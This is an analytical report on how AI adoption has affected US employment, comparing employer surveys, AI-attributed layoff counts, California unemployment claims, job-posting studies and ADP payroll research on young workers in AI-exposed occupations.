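Three surveys have asked employers how AI has changed their staffing. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York adds questions on AI to its August survey of regional businesses, and Liberty Street Economics' *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) reports the most recent results. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in four countries. De Lima, Johnston and Malin report a worldwide survey by S&P Global, a financial data company. The New York Fed figures on expectations in the table come from its 2025 survey, described in Liberty Street Economics' *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025).

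| Survey | Respondents | Measure | What firms did | What firms expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Fed (Liberty Street Economics) | Service firms using AI in New York and northern New Jersey | Share of firms, over six months | 4% laid off staff because of AI, 15% hired fewer people, 13% hired more | 13% expected layoffs, nearly 25% expected to hire fewer people |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives, November 2025 to January 2026 | Average effect of AI on the firm's employment, over three years | US −0.09%, UK −0.14%, Germany +0.07%, Australia +0.32% | US −1.2%, UK −1.4%, smaller effects in Germany and Australia |
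| S&P Global (De Lima and colleagues) | Private firms worldwide | Share of firms adding staff because of AI minus share cutting, over 12 months | −5 points | −2 points |

Only the New York Fed separates past layoffs from reduced hiring, and nearly four times as many firms reported reduced hiring as layoffs. It asked whether firms had hired fewer workers than they would have without AI, so the answers can include jobs that were never created. But respondents have to guess how many workers they would otherwise have hired.

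These percentages cover only firms that use AI, so they understate the change across all firms. From 2025 to 2026, the share of AI-using service firms that had hired fewer people because of AI rose from 12% to 15%, while the share of service firms using AI rose from 40% to 61%. The share of all service firms hiring less because of AI therefore rose from about 5% to about 9%. The share hiring more because of AI rose from about 4% to about 8%, so the two groups were nearly equal in size, though the survey doesn't measure how many jobs each added or cut. In 2025, both the decreases and the increases in hiring were concentrated in jobs that require a degree. No manufacturer reported AI-related layoffs in any of the three years.

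Firms' expectations have been a poor guide to later AI layoffs. In 2024, about 13% of the service firms expected to lay off workers because of AI, and a year later 1% reported having done so. In 2025, 13% expected layoffs, and in 2026, 4% reported them. The comparison is inexact because firms forecast the six months after each survey but reported on the six months before the next one, and many firms had started using AI in between.

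The executives in the four-country survey also expected much larger effects than they had seen. In early 2025, British executives told Yotzov and colleagues that they expected AI to cut employment by 0.8% over three years. By the following winter, their forecast had risen to 1.4%. The same panels have predicted their firms' total sales and employment a year ahead quite accurately, which is a reason to take their views seriously. But executives have almost no experience with the effects of AI, compared with years of experience with ordinary sales and staffing.

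The survey's averages could also understate severe cuts at a few firms. Executives chose from five answers, ranging from an increase of more than 5% to a decrease of more than 5%. To calculate an average, the team counted every change of more than 5% as 7.5% and every smaller change as 2.5%. A firm that had cut 40% of its staff would be counted as having cut 7.5%.

S&P Global's figures are harder to interpret because they are net balances. A balance of −5 points could mean that 5% of firms cut staff and none added any, or that 25% cut and 20% added. The results by firm size are more informative. Large firms reported a balance of −8 points over the past year and expected −13 points over the next, while small and medium-sized firms expected slightly positive balances. Because large firms each employ more people, a balance that counts every firm equally probably understates the effect on jobs.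 An earlier S&P Global survey found a neutral to slightly positive effect, so employers' reports have since become more negative.

### Job cuts that employers blame on AI

The most widely quoted figures on AI layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that American employers have announced and sorts them by industry, state and the reason the employer gave. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) appeared in October, but its figure covers only January to July. By the end of November, employers had attributed 142,393 of the year's job cuts to AI, or 21% of all announced cuts, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The total for the same months of 2025 was 54,694.

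AI's share of announced job cuts rose from about 5% to 21%, but part of that rise came from a 41% fall in total cuts. This year's cuts attributed to AI equal 12% of the 2025 total. Much of the fall in total cuts was unrelated to AI. Announced government job cuts, for example, dropped by 92% from their 2025 level (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*).

The monthly figures are volatile. Employers blamed AI for 1,265 cuts in October and 20,992 in November, and a single company may account for most of the increase. Procter & Gamble, the consumer goods manufacturer, said in November that it would cut 20% to 30% of the jobs in its product supply division by 2030, citing AI as one cause. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, had 15,790, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If Procter & Gamble's plan explains most of the increase,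 the November count includes job losses that would be spread over four years and might not happen.

The count is also small relative to the labour market. Employers have blamed AI for an average of about 13,000 job cuts a month this year, while American employers lay off or discharge well over a million people in a typical month. The count leaves out reduced hiring, so it would not include the bank that cut its hiring from 300 to 240.

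The count of layoffs attributed to AI could be too high or too low, because employers have reasons both to overstate and to understate AI's role. A chief executive who blames AI for a layoff can present it as progress, whereas blaming weak sales or excessive hiring means admitting a problem. Investors may also reward the AI explanation with a higher share price. But replacing people with software can damage a firm's reputation with customers and politicians, and employees will be reluctant to adopt AI tools that they think will replace them.

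Some layoffs are related to AI even though AI has not taken over anyone's work. DL News' *Jack Dorsey’s Block slashes 40% of staff in major AI-driven restructuring* mentions that Amazon laid off 16,000 employees in January 2026, which its chief financial officer attributed to cost reductions as the company increased its spending on AI. Cutting staff to pay for data centres is displacement in a loose sense, but not substitution, and the jobs could return if the spending slowed. A layoff described as "due to AI" can therefore mean that AI replaced the workers or that the company cut staff to fund its AI spending.

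### Block

On 26 February 2026, Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, announced it would cut more than 4,000 of its roughly 10,000 jobs. Jack Dorsey, its chief executive, said a much smaller team using AI tools could do more and do it better. Reuters' *Jack Dorsey’s Block to cut over 4,000 jobs as AI use expands* (2026) reported that Block's shares rose 22% in after-hours trading.

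There is some support for Block's claim that AI led to the layoffs, since the company had invested heavily in AI and built its own AI tool, Goose. But Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) reports that Block had also been restructuring since 2024 while its share price lagged. It had already gone through several rounds of layoffs, and DL News points out that this was the first one it blamed on AI. Dorsey admitted that Block had hired too many people during the pandemic because he had built separate organisations for Square and Cash App, though he said the company had corrected this by mid-2024. Critics suspected Block of presenting ordinary cost-cutting as the result of AI, which Bloomberg's *Dorsey’s 4,000 Job Cuts at Block Arouse Suspicions of AI-Washing* (2026) calls "AI-washing".

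The rise in the share price fits the view that investors reward companies for citing AI, but removing 40% of a payroll increases expected profits whatever the reason. Separating the two effects would require comparing share prices after similar layoffs that companies explained differently.

Block's later results will only partly test Dorsey's explanation for the layoffs. If sales hold steady with 40% fewer staff, revenue per employee will rise by two-thirds, whether AI took over the work or the company had been overstaffed. Rehiring or a jump in contractor spending would count against his explanation. The strongest evidence would be records of which tasks the departed staff did and who or what does them now, but companies rarely publish such records.

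Dorsey also predicted that most companies would make similar cuts within a year (Angelo, 2026, *Block CEO Jack Dorsey lays off nearly half of his staff*). Nine months later, there was no sign of this. Employers had announced 692,510 job cuts from January to November, the lowest total for those months since 2023.

### Unemployment claims in California

Unemployment insurance claims come from the people who lost their jobs, so they don't rely on employers' stated reasons for layoffs. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) sorted California claims by the AI exposure of each claimant's last occupation, which claimants choose from a list when they file. The team classed an occupation as highly exposed if its β score was at least 0.49, the threshold for the top quarter of scores, and repeated the analysis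 with a measure based on use of Claude.

The team found no statewide surge in claims from highly exposed occupations up to May 2026. These occupations accounted for 27.8% of claims in 2017 to 2019 and 30.3% in 2023 to 2025, a difference that was not statistically significant. The California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026) still showed no surge in its October figures, with highly exposed workers filing about 49,800 claims a month, 1.3% fewer than in the previous update.

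People with a bachelor's degree are the exception. Monthly claims from those in highly exposed occupations rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from graduates in less exposed occupations rose less. Claims from workers in highly exposed occupations also rose by more than 50% in the San Francisco Bay Area.

The timing makes AI an unlikely cause of the peak. Few firms used generative AI by July 2023, and technology companies were laying off staff they had hired during the pandemic. In the Bay Area, the average exposure of claimants' occupations began to rise several months before ChatGPT came out. Hyman and colleagues accept that the initial jump probably reflects the aftermath of the pandemic, but find it harder to explain why claims stayed high into 2026. AI is a plausible cause for that later period. However,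 the figures are numbers of claims, not rates, so if more graduates work in exposed occupations than before the pandemic, claims will rise even if each graduate's risk of losing a job is the same.

To check that the data could detect AI layoffs, the team looked at six large employers that had publicly announced "AI-driven" mass layoffs between March 2024 and April 2025. Claims from their former staff had totalled about 100 a week and rose sharply in the week of the layoffs, mostly among people in highly exposed occupations. About 58% of the affected employees filed a claim within ten weeks. This is good evidence that claims data quickly register large layoffs of exposed workers, but it does not show that AI caused them. The team identified the employers from company statements and press coverage, and claims would have risen in the same way if a firm had falsely blamed AI.

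Claims data also miss most of the effects of a hiring freeze, and many young workers who lose a job haven't worked long enough to qualify for benefits. Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate rise in claims among younger workers, which they note is unsurprising because this group seldom files. Nearly 75% of all unemployed people did not apply for benefits in 2022, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures cited by Fortune.

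### The missing white-collar jobs

Jobs that firms never fill don't appear in unemployment claims or layoff announcements, so researchers have to estimate how many jobs there would otherwise have been. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, published an estimate that extended the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment and compared it with the actual figure. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that the trend implies about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual figure of about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

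The researchers say that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". This is plausible because layoffs are low, but the shortfall alone can't show it, since employment would fall whether firms hired fewer people or laid more off. The researchers also acknowledge that higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring may explain part of the gap.

The estimate depends heavily on the projection. The shortfall is about 4.5% of the projected total, built up over nearly seven years. It would disappear if underlying white-collar employment had grown about 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly since 2019 than before, for example because the population was ageing. The period from 2005 to 2019 also includes a deep recession and a long recovery, so a different starting year could give quite a different result.

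A rough comparison with the employer surveys suggests that AI explains only a small part of the shortfall. American executives told Yotzov and colleagues in November 2025 that AI had reduced their firms' employment by an average of 0.09% over three years. Applied to about 160 million payroll jobs, that is roughly 150,000 jobs, or a tenth of the shortfall, even if all of them were white-collar. The true number could be higher, because the survey's method understates very large cuts, executives may not recognise business they lost to rivals that use AI, and AI use has grown since they answered. But AI could account for most of the 1.5 million missing jobs only if its effect on firms was several times what their executives estimated, or if that effect grew enormously within a year.

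## Online job postings

Job postings show cuts in hiring more directly than layoff counts or projected employment trends, because a firm that wants fewer new workers will usually post fewer jobs. Postings also show the employer, the occupation and the date, a combination that no official survey in the United States publishes. But the number of postings can change for reasons that have little to do with hiring.

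### How Lightcast and Indeed collect postings

Most American studies use data from Lightcast, a labour-market data company formerly called Burning Glass Technologies. According to Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology*, its software visits job boards and company websites, copies new advertisements and classifies them by employer, occupation, location and skills. It draws on more than 220,000 current and past sources. Lightcast adds each month's postings a few days into the next month, whereas figures from JOLTS, the official survey of openings and hires, come out about five weeks after the month ends.

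The same job often appears on several sites, so Lightcast treats a new advertisement as a duplicate if it has the same title, employer and location as one from the previous 60 days. These checks remove up to 80% of the advertisements it collects, but the resulting count can still be too high or too low. Lightcast gives the example of an employer that runs one advertisement every day for a year on different sites, which would count as six postings. A firm that advertises separately for ten identical clerk jobs in one city might be counted as having only one posting.

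According to the Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, the site gathers postings from employers' own pages and recruitment software as well as from employers that advertise with it, and removes duplicates. The Hiring Lab publishes an index of postings, averaged over seven days, with the level on 1 February 2020 set to 100, so a reading of 105 means 5% more postings than just before the pandemic.

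Studies can count new postings, which first appeared in a given month, or active postings, which are still online. The two are linked by how long advertisements stay up:

active postings ≈ new postings per month × months online

New postings are a safer measure of demand for workers than active postings, which also increase when jobs take longer to fill. A firm that publishes 100 advertisements a month and leaves each up for one month has about 100 active at any time. If it starts taking two months to fill each job, it will have about 200 active, although it is hiring no more people than before.

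Coverage is also uneven. An OECD paper, *How well do online job postings match national sources*, compared Lightcast with official vacancy data in four English-speaking countries and found a much better match by region than by occupation or industry. This is a problem for research on AI, which depends on comparing occupations. Dodini and Smith, in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, mention that farming, construction, building maintenance and personal services are under-represented. Much of this work has low AI exposure, so the data under-represent some of the jobs that researchers use as a comparison group.

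### Advertisements without hires, and hires without advertisements

Some employers advertise with no particular vacancy in mind. Axios (2026) gives the example of a restaurant that always needs servers and so never takes its advertisement down. Other firms reportedly advertise to build a pool of applicants or to look as if they are growing. Job seekers call an advertisement a "ghost job" if the employer does not intend to hire anyone through it.

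Estimates of how many postings fail to produce a hire vary widely. *Why is it so hard to find a job now?* (2024) cites the chief economist of Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, who put the share at one in five in 2018 and one in two in 2024. SHRM, the association of human resources professionals, cites the recruitment software company Greenhouse, which found that about 20% of listings led to no hiring activity in any given quarter since 2022. If Revelio's figures are right, 100 postings that once produced about 80 hires now produce about 50. A firm could then advertise as many jobs as before while hiring over a third fewer people, so a steady number of postings would be weak evidence that hiring is holding up.

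JOLTS counts job openings on a single day at the end of the month but hires over the whole month, so the gap between the two doesn't measure how many openings go unfilled. Grigera Naón (2026), in *Arizona senator warns ‘ghost jobs’ are warping labor data*, uses this gap for a popular estimate that roughly one in three advertised positions did not lead to a hire, based on 7.6 million openings and 5.1 million hires in April 2026. If employers filled every opening and took a month and a half on average to do it, the survey would show the same two numbers (5.1 × 1.5 ≈ 7.6).

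Firms also hire without advertising, for example through referrals or by taking back former staff. *The Establishment-Level Behavior of Vacancies and Hiring* (Davis, Faberman and Haltiwanger, 2013) used JOLTS data on individual workplaces and found that fast-growing employers fill their openings much more quickly. It also found that employers relied heavily on ways of adjusting hiring other than changing the number of vacancies. A firm that wants fewer recruits can keep its advertisements up and become slower or choosier, so hiring may fall well before postings do, or by much more.

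AI may be increasing the number of job postings. *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* (Wiles and Horton, 2025) reports an experiment in which an online marketplace for remote work offered a random group of new employers an AI-written first draft of their job post. Those employers were 19% more likely to post a job and spent 44% less time writing. According to MIT Sloan's *What can happen when employers use AI to write job posts*, posts written with AI were 15% less likely to lead to a hire. The two effects roughly cancel (1.19 × 0.85 ≈ 1.01), which fits the finding that the number of matches did not increase. The extra posts came from employers who were less serious about hiring.

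The experiment included 181,962 employers, but all of them were using the marketplace for the first time, in the summer of 2023. An earlier draft, *More, but Worse* (2024), notes that only 25% of first-time employers who start a post publish it, compared with 92% of those who have posted before. AI drafts therefore have much less room to increase postings from experienced employers, and in a large company the obstacle is more often the budget for the job than writing the advertisement. Still, firms that use AI for other work probably also use it for recruitment, in which case any extra advertisements would appear at the same firms where researchers are looking for a decline.

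### Postings after firms adopt AI

The largest study of AI adoption and postings found almost no relationship between them. Liu and Webber (2026), in *AI Adoption and Firms' Job-Posting Behavior*, a Federal Reserve note, used Lightcast data on more than a million firms from September 2023 to November 2025. They estimated an equation of this form:

log(new postings) = b × AI adoption some months earlier + fixed effects

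The fixed effects remove lasting differences between firms or industries, and changes that affect the whole economy in a given month. Because nobody knows how quickly AI changes hiring, Liu and Webber ran the calculation with adoption measured 1, 3, 6 and 12 months earlier.

The paper measures adoption in two ways. For 72 industries, it uses the share of businesses that told the Census Bureau's BTOS survey they used AI or planned to within six months. For individual firms, it uses the share of a firm's earlier postings that asked for experience with AI or machine learning. The table gives the paper's estimates of b, with an asterisk marking those that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

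| Measure of adoption | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry: businesses using AI | 0.341 | 0.286 | −0.032 | 0.494 |
| Industry: businesses planning to use AI | 0.551* | 0.111 | 0.129 | 0.142 |
| Firm: all firms | 0.082* | 0.056* | 0.028* | −0.0002 |
| Firm: those that ever asked for AI skills | 0.084* | 0.057* | 0.029* | 0.001 |
| Firm: those with at least 300 postings | 0.210* | 0.157* | 0.072* | 0.015 |

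These estimates of b are for a move from no adoption to complete adoption, but firms on average asked for AI skills in only 1.6% of their postings. Even if the relationship were causal, AI would have raised postings by only about 0.13% on the one-month estimate (0.082 × 0.016) and by less at longer lags. Liu and Webber treat this as zero and think it more likely that firms that invest in AI tend to hire more anyway. The estimates shrink at longer lags, which fits that view, since a burst of hiring would include some AI specialists and then slow over the following year.

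The industry estimates are much less precise. The six-month estimate is −0.032, with a margin of error from about −0.40 to 0.34. Since roughly 10% of businesses use AI, that range corresponds to anything from 4% fewer postings to 3.4% more. Liu and Webber are right that they found no evidence of a decline, but they could have missed a modest one.

The firm estimates are precise, but asking for AI skills is a narrow sign of adoption. In 2025, 5.5% of firms asked for them, while 10% of businesses in the census survey said they used AI to produce goods or services. The Indeed Hiring Lab found that a similar share of firms, 5.7%, mentioned AI in a posting, and that 1% of firms published almost 90% of those postings. A retailer that buys a chatbot and stops recruiting for its call centre does not need machine-learning engineers, so Liu and Webber's measure would class it as a non-adopter. Its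 fall in postings would then make the adopters' hiring look stronger by comparison.

A firm's total job postings can also hide a steep fall in one occupation, as industry totals do in the official payroll survey. If an insurer cuts its monthly postings for claims clerks from 30 to 10 and adds 20 for salespeople and engineers, its total stays the same. Liu and Webber say their results would be consistent with this kind of shift.

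The analysis may also miss complete hiring freezes, because the logarithm of zero is undefined and months without postings normally drop out of calculations that use logarithms. The main sample has 7.3 million monthly records for 1.05 million firms, an average of seven months per firm out of a possible 27, which suggests that months without postings were dropped. Liu and Webber got much the same results with plain counts instead of logarithms, but this addresses the problem only if those counts include the months without postings.

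### Postings for exposed occupations

Comparing occupations avoids the problem of the insurer's clerks. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (Audoly, Guerin and Topa, New York Fed, 2026) tracks the gap in postings between occupations highly exposed to AI and the rest from 2018 to 2025. It classes an occupation as highly exposed if it scores at least 0.2 on Anthropic's exposure measure, which draws on what people use Claude for.

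Job postings for occupations highly exposed to AI fell relative to those for less exposed occupations, but the decline began before 2022 and shows no clear break after the release of ChatGPT. The gap also stopped widening after 2023, even though AI use was spreading and any effect of AI should have grown with it. Something else may have opened the gap and AI may since have kept it from closing, but the postings provide no particular evidence for this.

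Iscenko and Millet (2026), the Google economists who thought interest rates were a more likely cause than AI, find that postings for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply during the rest of that year. This is compatible with the New York Fed's earlier date, because an occupation's postings can fall relative to other occupations' postings while still increasing in number.

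The New York Fed team also compared junior and senior postings within highly exposed occupations. If AI mainly replaced beginners, junior postings should have fallen more than senior ones, but the difference between the two moved up and down without a trend. However, the comparison may rest on a small part of the data, because Lightcast labels a posting junior or senior only if the wording is clear. In the sample used in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026), which comes from the same database, 87% of postings had neither label. Those postings probably include many jobs that go to new graduates.

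Dodini and Smith, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, reached a different conclusion from similar data. They compared occupations in the same industry in Texas that were more and less exposed to AI. Postings had fallen by 5% by the end of 2023, and by about 8% in early 2025, for each additional 10 percentage points of an occupation's tasks that AI could automate. National data gave similar results. Firms that were present throughout the period cut their postings by about as much, so new companies that need fewer staff don't explain the decline. Dodini and Smith estimate that AI reduced total online postings in Texas by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025.

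Comparing jobs within an industry prevents a slump in the technology industry from being mistaken for an effect of AI. It doesn't rule out a shock to one occupation across many industries, such as a general pullback in hiring software developers after the pandemic. The timing also makes it harder to attribute the 8% fall to AI. More than half of it had happened by the end of 2023, when, as Iscenko and Millet point out, fewer than 10% of large businesses were even planning to use AI in the next six months. AI is a more plausible cause of the later part of the decline, but the two regional banks disagree about that period, in which the New York Fed found a stable gap. They disagree possibly because the New York Fed compared two broad groups, while the Dallas Fed used the full range of exposure scores.

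The studies are easier to reconcile on the overall size of the effect. The Dallas estimate of a 2.6% fall in postings lies within the margin of error of Liu and Webber's industry estimates, so it could be right without contradicting them.

### AI agents and listed companies

The strongest evidence of an effect comes from a more recent period and concerns AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) studied 34.8 million postings from 1,784 listed American companies. They had no direct record of companies' agent use, so they inferred exposure from share prices.

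They first measured how fast agent use grew each week on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of AI models. They then estimated what they call each company's agentic beta, which is how much its share price tended to move in weeks when agent use grew quickly, after allowing for the movement of the whole stock market. Finally, they checked whether companies with a higher agentic beta later published fewer job advertisements.

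The main test compares companies' job postings before and after September 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a tool for delegating programming work to agents. Over the next six months, posting growth was 4.7% lower for each additional standard deviation of exposure to AI (a typical difference between companies). The decline was concentrated in non-senior jobs, with no significant change for senior ones. More and less exposed companies had not differed significantly in any month from January 2024 until the release. The New York Fed's comparison of occupations does not show the same similarity between groups beforehand.

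The evidence is still open to doubt because the score reflects what investors believe about a company, and they may mark its shares up or down for reasons that also affect its hiring. Companies with higher scores did mention AI agents more often in later filings, but the difference was small, at 1.4 percentage points per standard deviation against an average of 5.5%. The timing doesn't fit very well either, since the estimated gap went from 7.6% in January 2026 to 5.4% in June while agent use on OpenRouter grew thirteenfold. The monthly estimates are imprecise, but a gap that grew with agent use would have been more convincing.

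Over nine months, average job postings fell by only 1.3% in the most exposed quarter of companies and rose by 7.1% in the least exposed quarter. AI could produce this pattern if companies used agents instead of creating new jobs, but so could ordinary differences in company growth.

### Changes in the content of postings

Counts of job postings miss changes in what employers ask a worker to do. Wang and colleagues analysed the text of 9.4 million sampled American postings from January 2021 to June 2025. One language model listed the tasks in each posting, and a second rated each task's exposure to current AI tools, using categories close to those of Eloundou and colleagues. In Wang and colleagues' examples, a posting for a technical consultant scored 0.87 out of 1 and one for a retail sales associate scored 0.07. The second model applied the same standard to old and new postings, so the average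 score changes only if the postings do.

The average can fall because employers advertise fewer exposed jobs, or because they drop exposed tasks from the jobs they still advertise. Suppose half of all postings are for writers, with a score of 0.8, and half are for nurses, with a score of 0.2. The average is 0.5. Later, writers make up only 40% of postings, and their score has fallen to 0.7 because the advertisements no longer mention first drafts. The new average is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.40. The fall of 0.10 has three parts:

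- The change in the mix of jobs, at the old scores, contributes −0.06.
- The change in the writers' tasks, at the old mix, contributes −0.05.
- The overlap adds back 0.01, because the rewritten advertisements now make up a smaller share of the total.

In the real data, the average score peaked at 0.415 in early 2022, fell to 0.378 during 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onwards, changes in the mix of jobs made up 52% of the movement, changes within comparable jobs 39% and the overlap 9%. These percentages come from adding up the size of each part across quarters, regardless of direction, so they are not exact shares of the net fall. For senior jobs, changes in the mix accounted for 71%. Junior jobs had a larger overlap, at 22%, which means employers were often changing both the number of advertisements and the tasks in them for the same kinds of job.

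The change in the mix of jobs has the same timing problem as the New York Fed's gap. The average score peaked before ChatGPT existed, and employers began to move away from exposed senior jobs in the second quarter of 2022. The rewriting of jobs fits the timing of AI better, since it was close to zero until the third quarter of 2023 and then grew. It also remained when Wang and colleagues removed shifts between industries.

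However, a change in the wording of an advertisement may not mean that the work has changed. Wiles and Horton found that AI-drafted posts were more generic, and employers increasingly had access to such tools during these years. If a draft replaces a list of specific programming tasks with a few general phrases, the score can change while the job stays the same. Records of what employees do would help show whether their tasks changed. Even if they did, the content of postings would give early evidence of substitution, but not of how many jobs are lost.

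### Do postings fall before layoffs?

LinkUp, which sells job postings data, calls the data an early warning of layoffs. Its *AI Layoffs Show In Job Listings First* describes four companies whose listings fell "weeks to months before the cuts were announced" in 2026. The dates below come from LinkUp's own account.

| Company | Fall in active listings | When listings fell | News of the layoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
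| Block | About 330 to 65 | Late February 2026 | Announced 26 February |
| Oracle | About 4,500 to under 800 (engineering) | Late February 2026 | Press report 5 March, termination emails 31 March |
| Coinbase | About 580 to 110 (computing and mathematical jobs) | From late June 2025 into 2026 | Announced 5 May 2026 |
| Sprout Social | About 60 to 5 | Mid-July 2025 to mid-2026 | Board approval 8 July 2026, notices the following week |

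Block's case doesn't support the claim. In January, its listings were back at their highest level in about a year, which would have suggested confident recruiting a month before the company cut 40% of its staff. They dropped in the same month as the layoff announcement, possibly in the same week. At Oracle, listings fell about a month before the emails but only a week or two before the press reported the plan.

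Job listings at Coinbase and Sprout Social began falling much further ahead of the layoffs, but so gradually that it's unclear when an observer should have treated the decline as a warning. Coinbase was also facing a cryptocurrency downturn, which one analyst considered the real reason for its layoffs. Sprout Social's cut was its third since 2024, so a long decline in recruitment is unsurprising.

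The more serious problem is that LinkUp chose four companies that had all laid people off. Listings quite plausibly fall before layoffs, since few managers would recruit for jobs they are about to cut. But companies also take listings down when they have filled the jobs, missed a sales target or changed recruitment software. Without data on companies that laid nobody off after their listings collapsed, it's impossible to tell how many warnings would have been false alarms.

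A fair test would fix the rule in advance, for example a warning whenever a company's new postings fall by half over three months relative to others in its industry. The researcher would apply the rule to every company in the database and follow them all for a set period, perhaps six months. The results should include layoffs that came without a warning as well as false alarms. Lead time should end at the first public report of the cuts, which would shorten it by almost four weeks at Oracle.

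The test should also use the data as they stood on the day of each warning. Lightcast, for instance, reclassifies all its past postings every month, so a researcher looking back may see a cleaner pattern than anyone could have seen at the time. If the aim is to detect layoffs caused by AI, the test should compare companies that attributed their layoffs to AI with companies that made similar cuts for other reasons. If postings fell equally early in both groups, the fall would be a warning of layoffs in general.

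## Payroll records

Payroll records show that people were hired, unlike job postings, which show only that an employer may want to hire. Employers create a record for each person they pay, usually including the person's pay, age and job title. Payroll processors, companies that calculate and pay wages for other firms, hold these records for many employers. The largest in the United States is ADP, whose clients employ more than 26 million people, or about one in six American workers.

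### What a payroll processor sees

The official household survey is too small to follow a group such as programmers in their early twenties from month to month, and the official employer survey doesn't record occupation or age. A payroll processor can have both for everyone a client employs and can follow the same people over time. A worker who appears on a firm's payroll in May but not in April is a hire, and if that worker is gone in June, the firm has had a separation. With both counts, a researcher can tell whether a firm that hires fewer people is shrinking through attrition or has fewer leavers to replace.

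The ADP payroll data that researchers use don't distinguish resignations from layoffs, don't include contractors who invoice the firm, and don't show whether a firm uses AI. Researchers can't add data on AI use from other sources because ADP removes the firms' identities, so they have to sort workers by the AI exposure of their occupations instead.

### How the ADP study works

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP's payroll records to track employment by age and AI exposure. The first version appeared in August 2025, and the August 2026 revision includes data up to June 2026.

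The team kept only firms with records for every month from January 2021 to June 2026, because otherwise employment would appear to rise or fall whenever ADP won or lost a client. It then selected full-time employees under 70, which left between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. A smaller panel of firms goes back to January 2018 and shows trends before ChatGPT.

ADP uses more than 7,000 standardised job titles, and its research staff match each one to an official occupation. About 30% of workers have no job title on record. The team filled these gaps with the worker's most recent earlier title or, if there was none, the next later one, and dropped anyone it still couldn't classify.

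Filling gaps in job titles affects the size of the results. Employment of 22 to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 12% between November 2022 and June 2026 when gaps were filled using both earlier and later titles, by 7% using earlier titles only, and by 8% with no filling. Using later titles may enlarge the fall by missing some recent recruits. A title recorded in 2023 can fill a gap in 2022, but someone hired in spring 2026 may not have a later title yet. The same problem would affect less exposed jobs, so the difference between the groups is probably more reliable than the fall itself. With all three methods, employment fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed.

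The team sorted occupations into five groups by β score, the measure from "GPTs are GPTs". The groups contain similar numbers of occupations but very different numbers of workers. The employment shares in the table come from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which uses a similar sample of ADP clients.

| Exposure group | Examples of large occupations | Share of employment, November 2022 |
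|---|---|---|
| 1 (least exposed) | Freight labourers, cleaners, plumbers | 6.4% |
| 2 | Cooks, cashiers, electricians | 13.7% |
| 3 | Registered nurses, lorry drivers, shop assistants | 13.9% |
| 4 | Lawyers, marketing managers, graphic designers | 27.7% |
| 5 (most exposed) | Customer service staff, accountants, software developers | 38.3% |

The team divided workers into six age bands and scaled employment for each combination of age band and exposure so that November 2022 equals 1. The bands do not follow the same people over time. Nearly everyone aged 22 to 25 in November 2022 had turned 26 by June 2026, so a fall in this band means that firms employ fewer young people than they did in November 2022, not that the young people of 2022 lost their jobs.

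### Employment by age and exposure

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no broad loss of jobs. Employment in the panel rose by about 6% overall between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

Young workers did much worse. Employment of 22 to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline figure comes from dividing one by the other:

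0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81

If an exposed occupation employed 1,000 young people in November 2022, it would have employed 1,100 in June 2026 had it kept pace with less exposed work. It employed 890 instead, which is 19% fewer. Of the 210 missing jobs, 110 are a fall from the 2022 level and 100 are growth that didn't happen. The 19% figure therefore doesn't mean that 19% of young workers in exposed occupations lost their jobs.

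The calculation also assumes that AI did not affect the comparison group. But a graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, which lowers employment in the exposed group and raises it in the comparison group. In the extreme case, every young person shut out of an exposed job would find a less exposed one at a firm in the panel, and AI would have no effect on total employment of 22 to 25-year-olds. That total fell by about 2%. If both groups would have fallen by that much without AI, the shortfall in exposed jobs would be 9% (0.89 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.91). Even if AI caused the whole divergence, the true shortfall could lie anywhere between 9% and the calculation's result.

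Older workers show no comparable gap. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed groups of occupations grew by about 10%, much as it did in less exposed work. The gap shrinks gradually with age. In some of the team's estimates, workers aged 26 to 30 in the most exposed occupations also fell behind, but by less than half as much as those aged 22 to 25.

The shortfall among young workers barely shows in total employment because it affects so few people. In the Stanford lab's sample, 22 to 25-year-olds held 7.4% of 4.6 million jobs in November 2022, or about 340,000. About 57% of young workers in the study were in the two most exposed groups. Applying the study's figures to the lab's sample gives a shortfall of roughly 41,000 jobs, less than 1% of all jobs in the sample.

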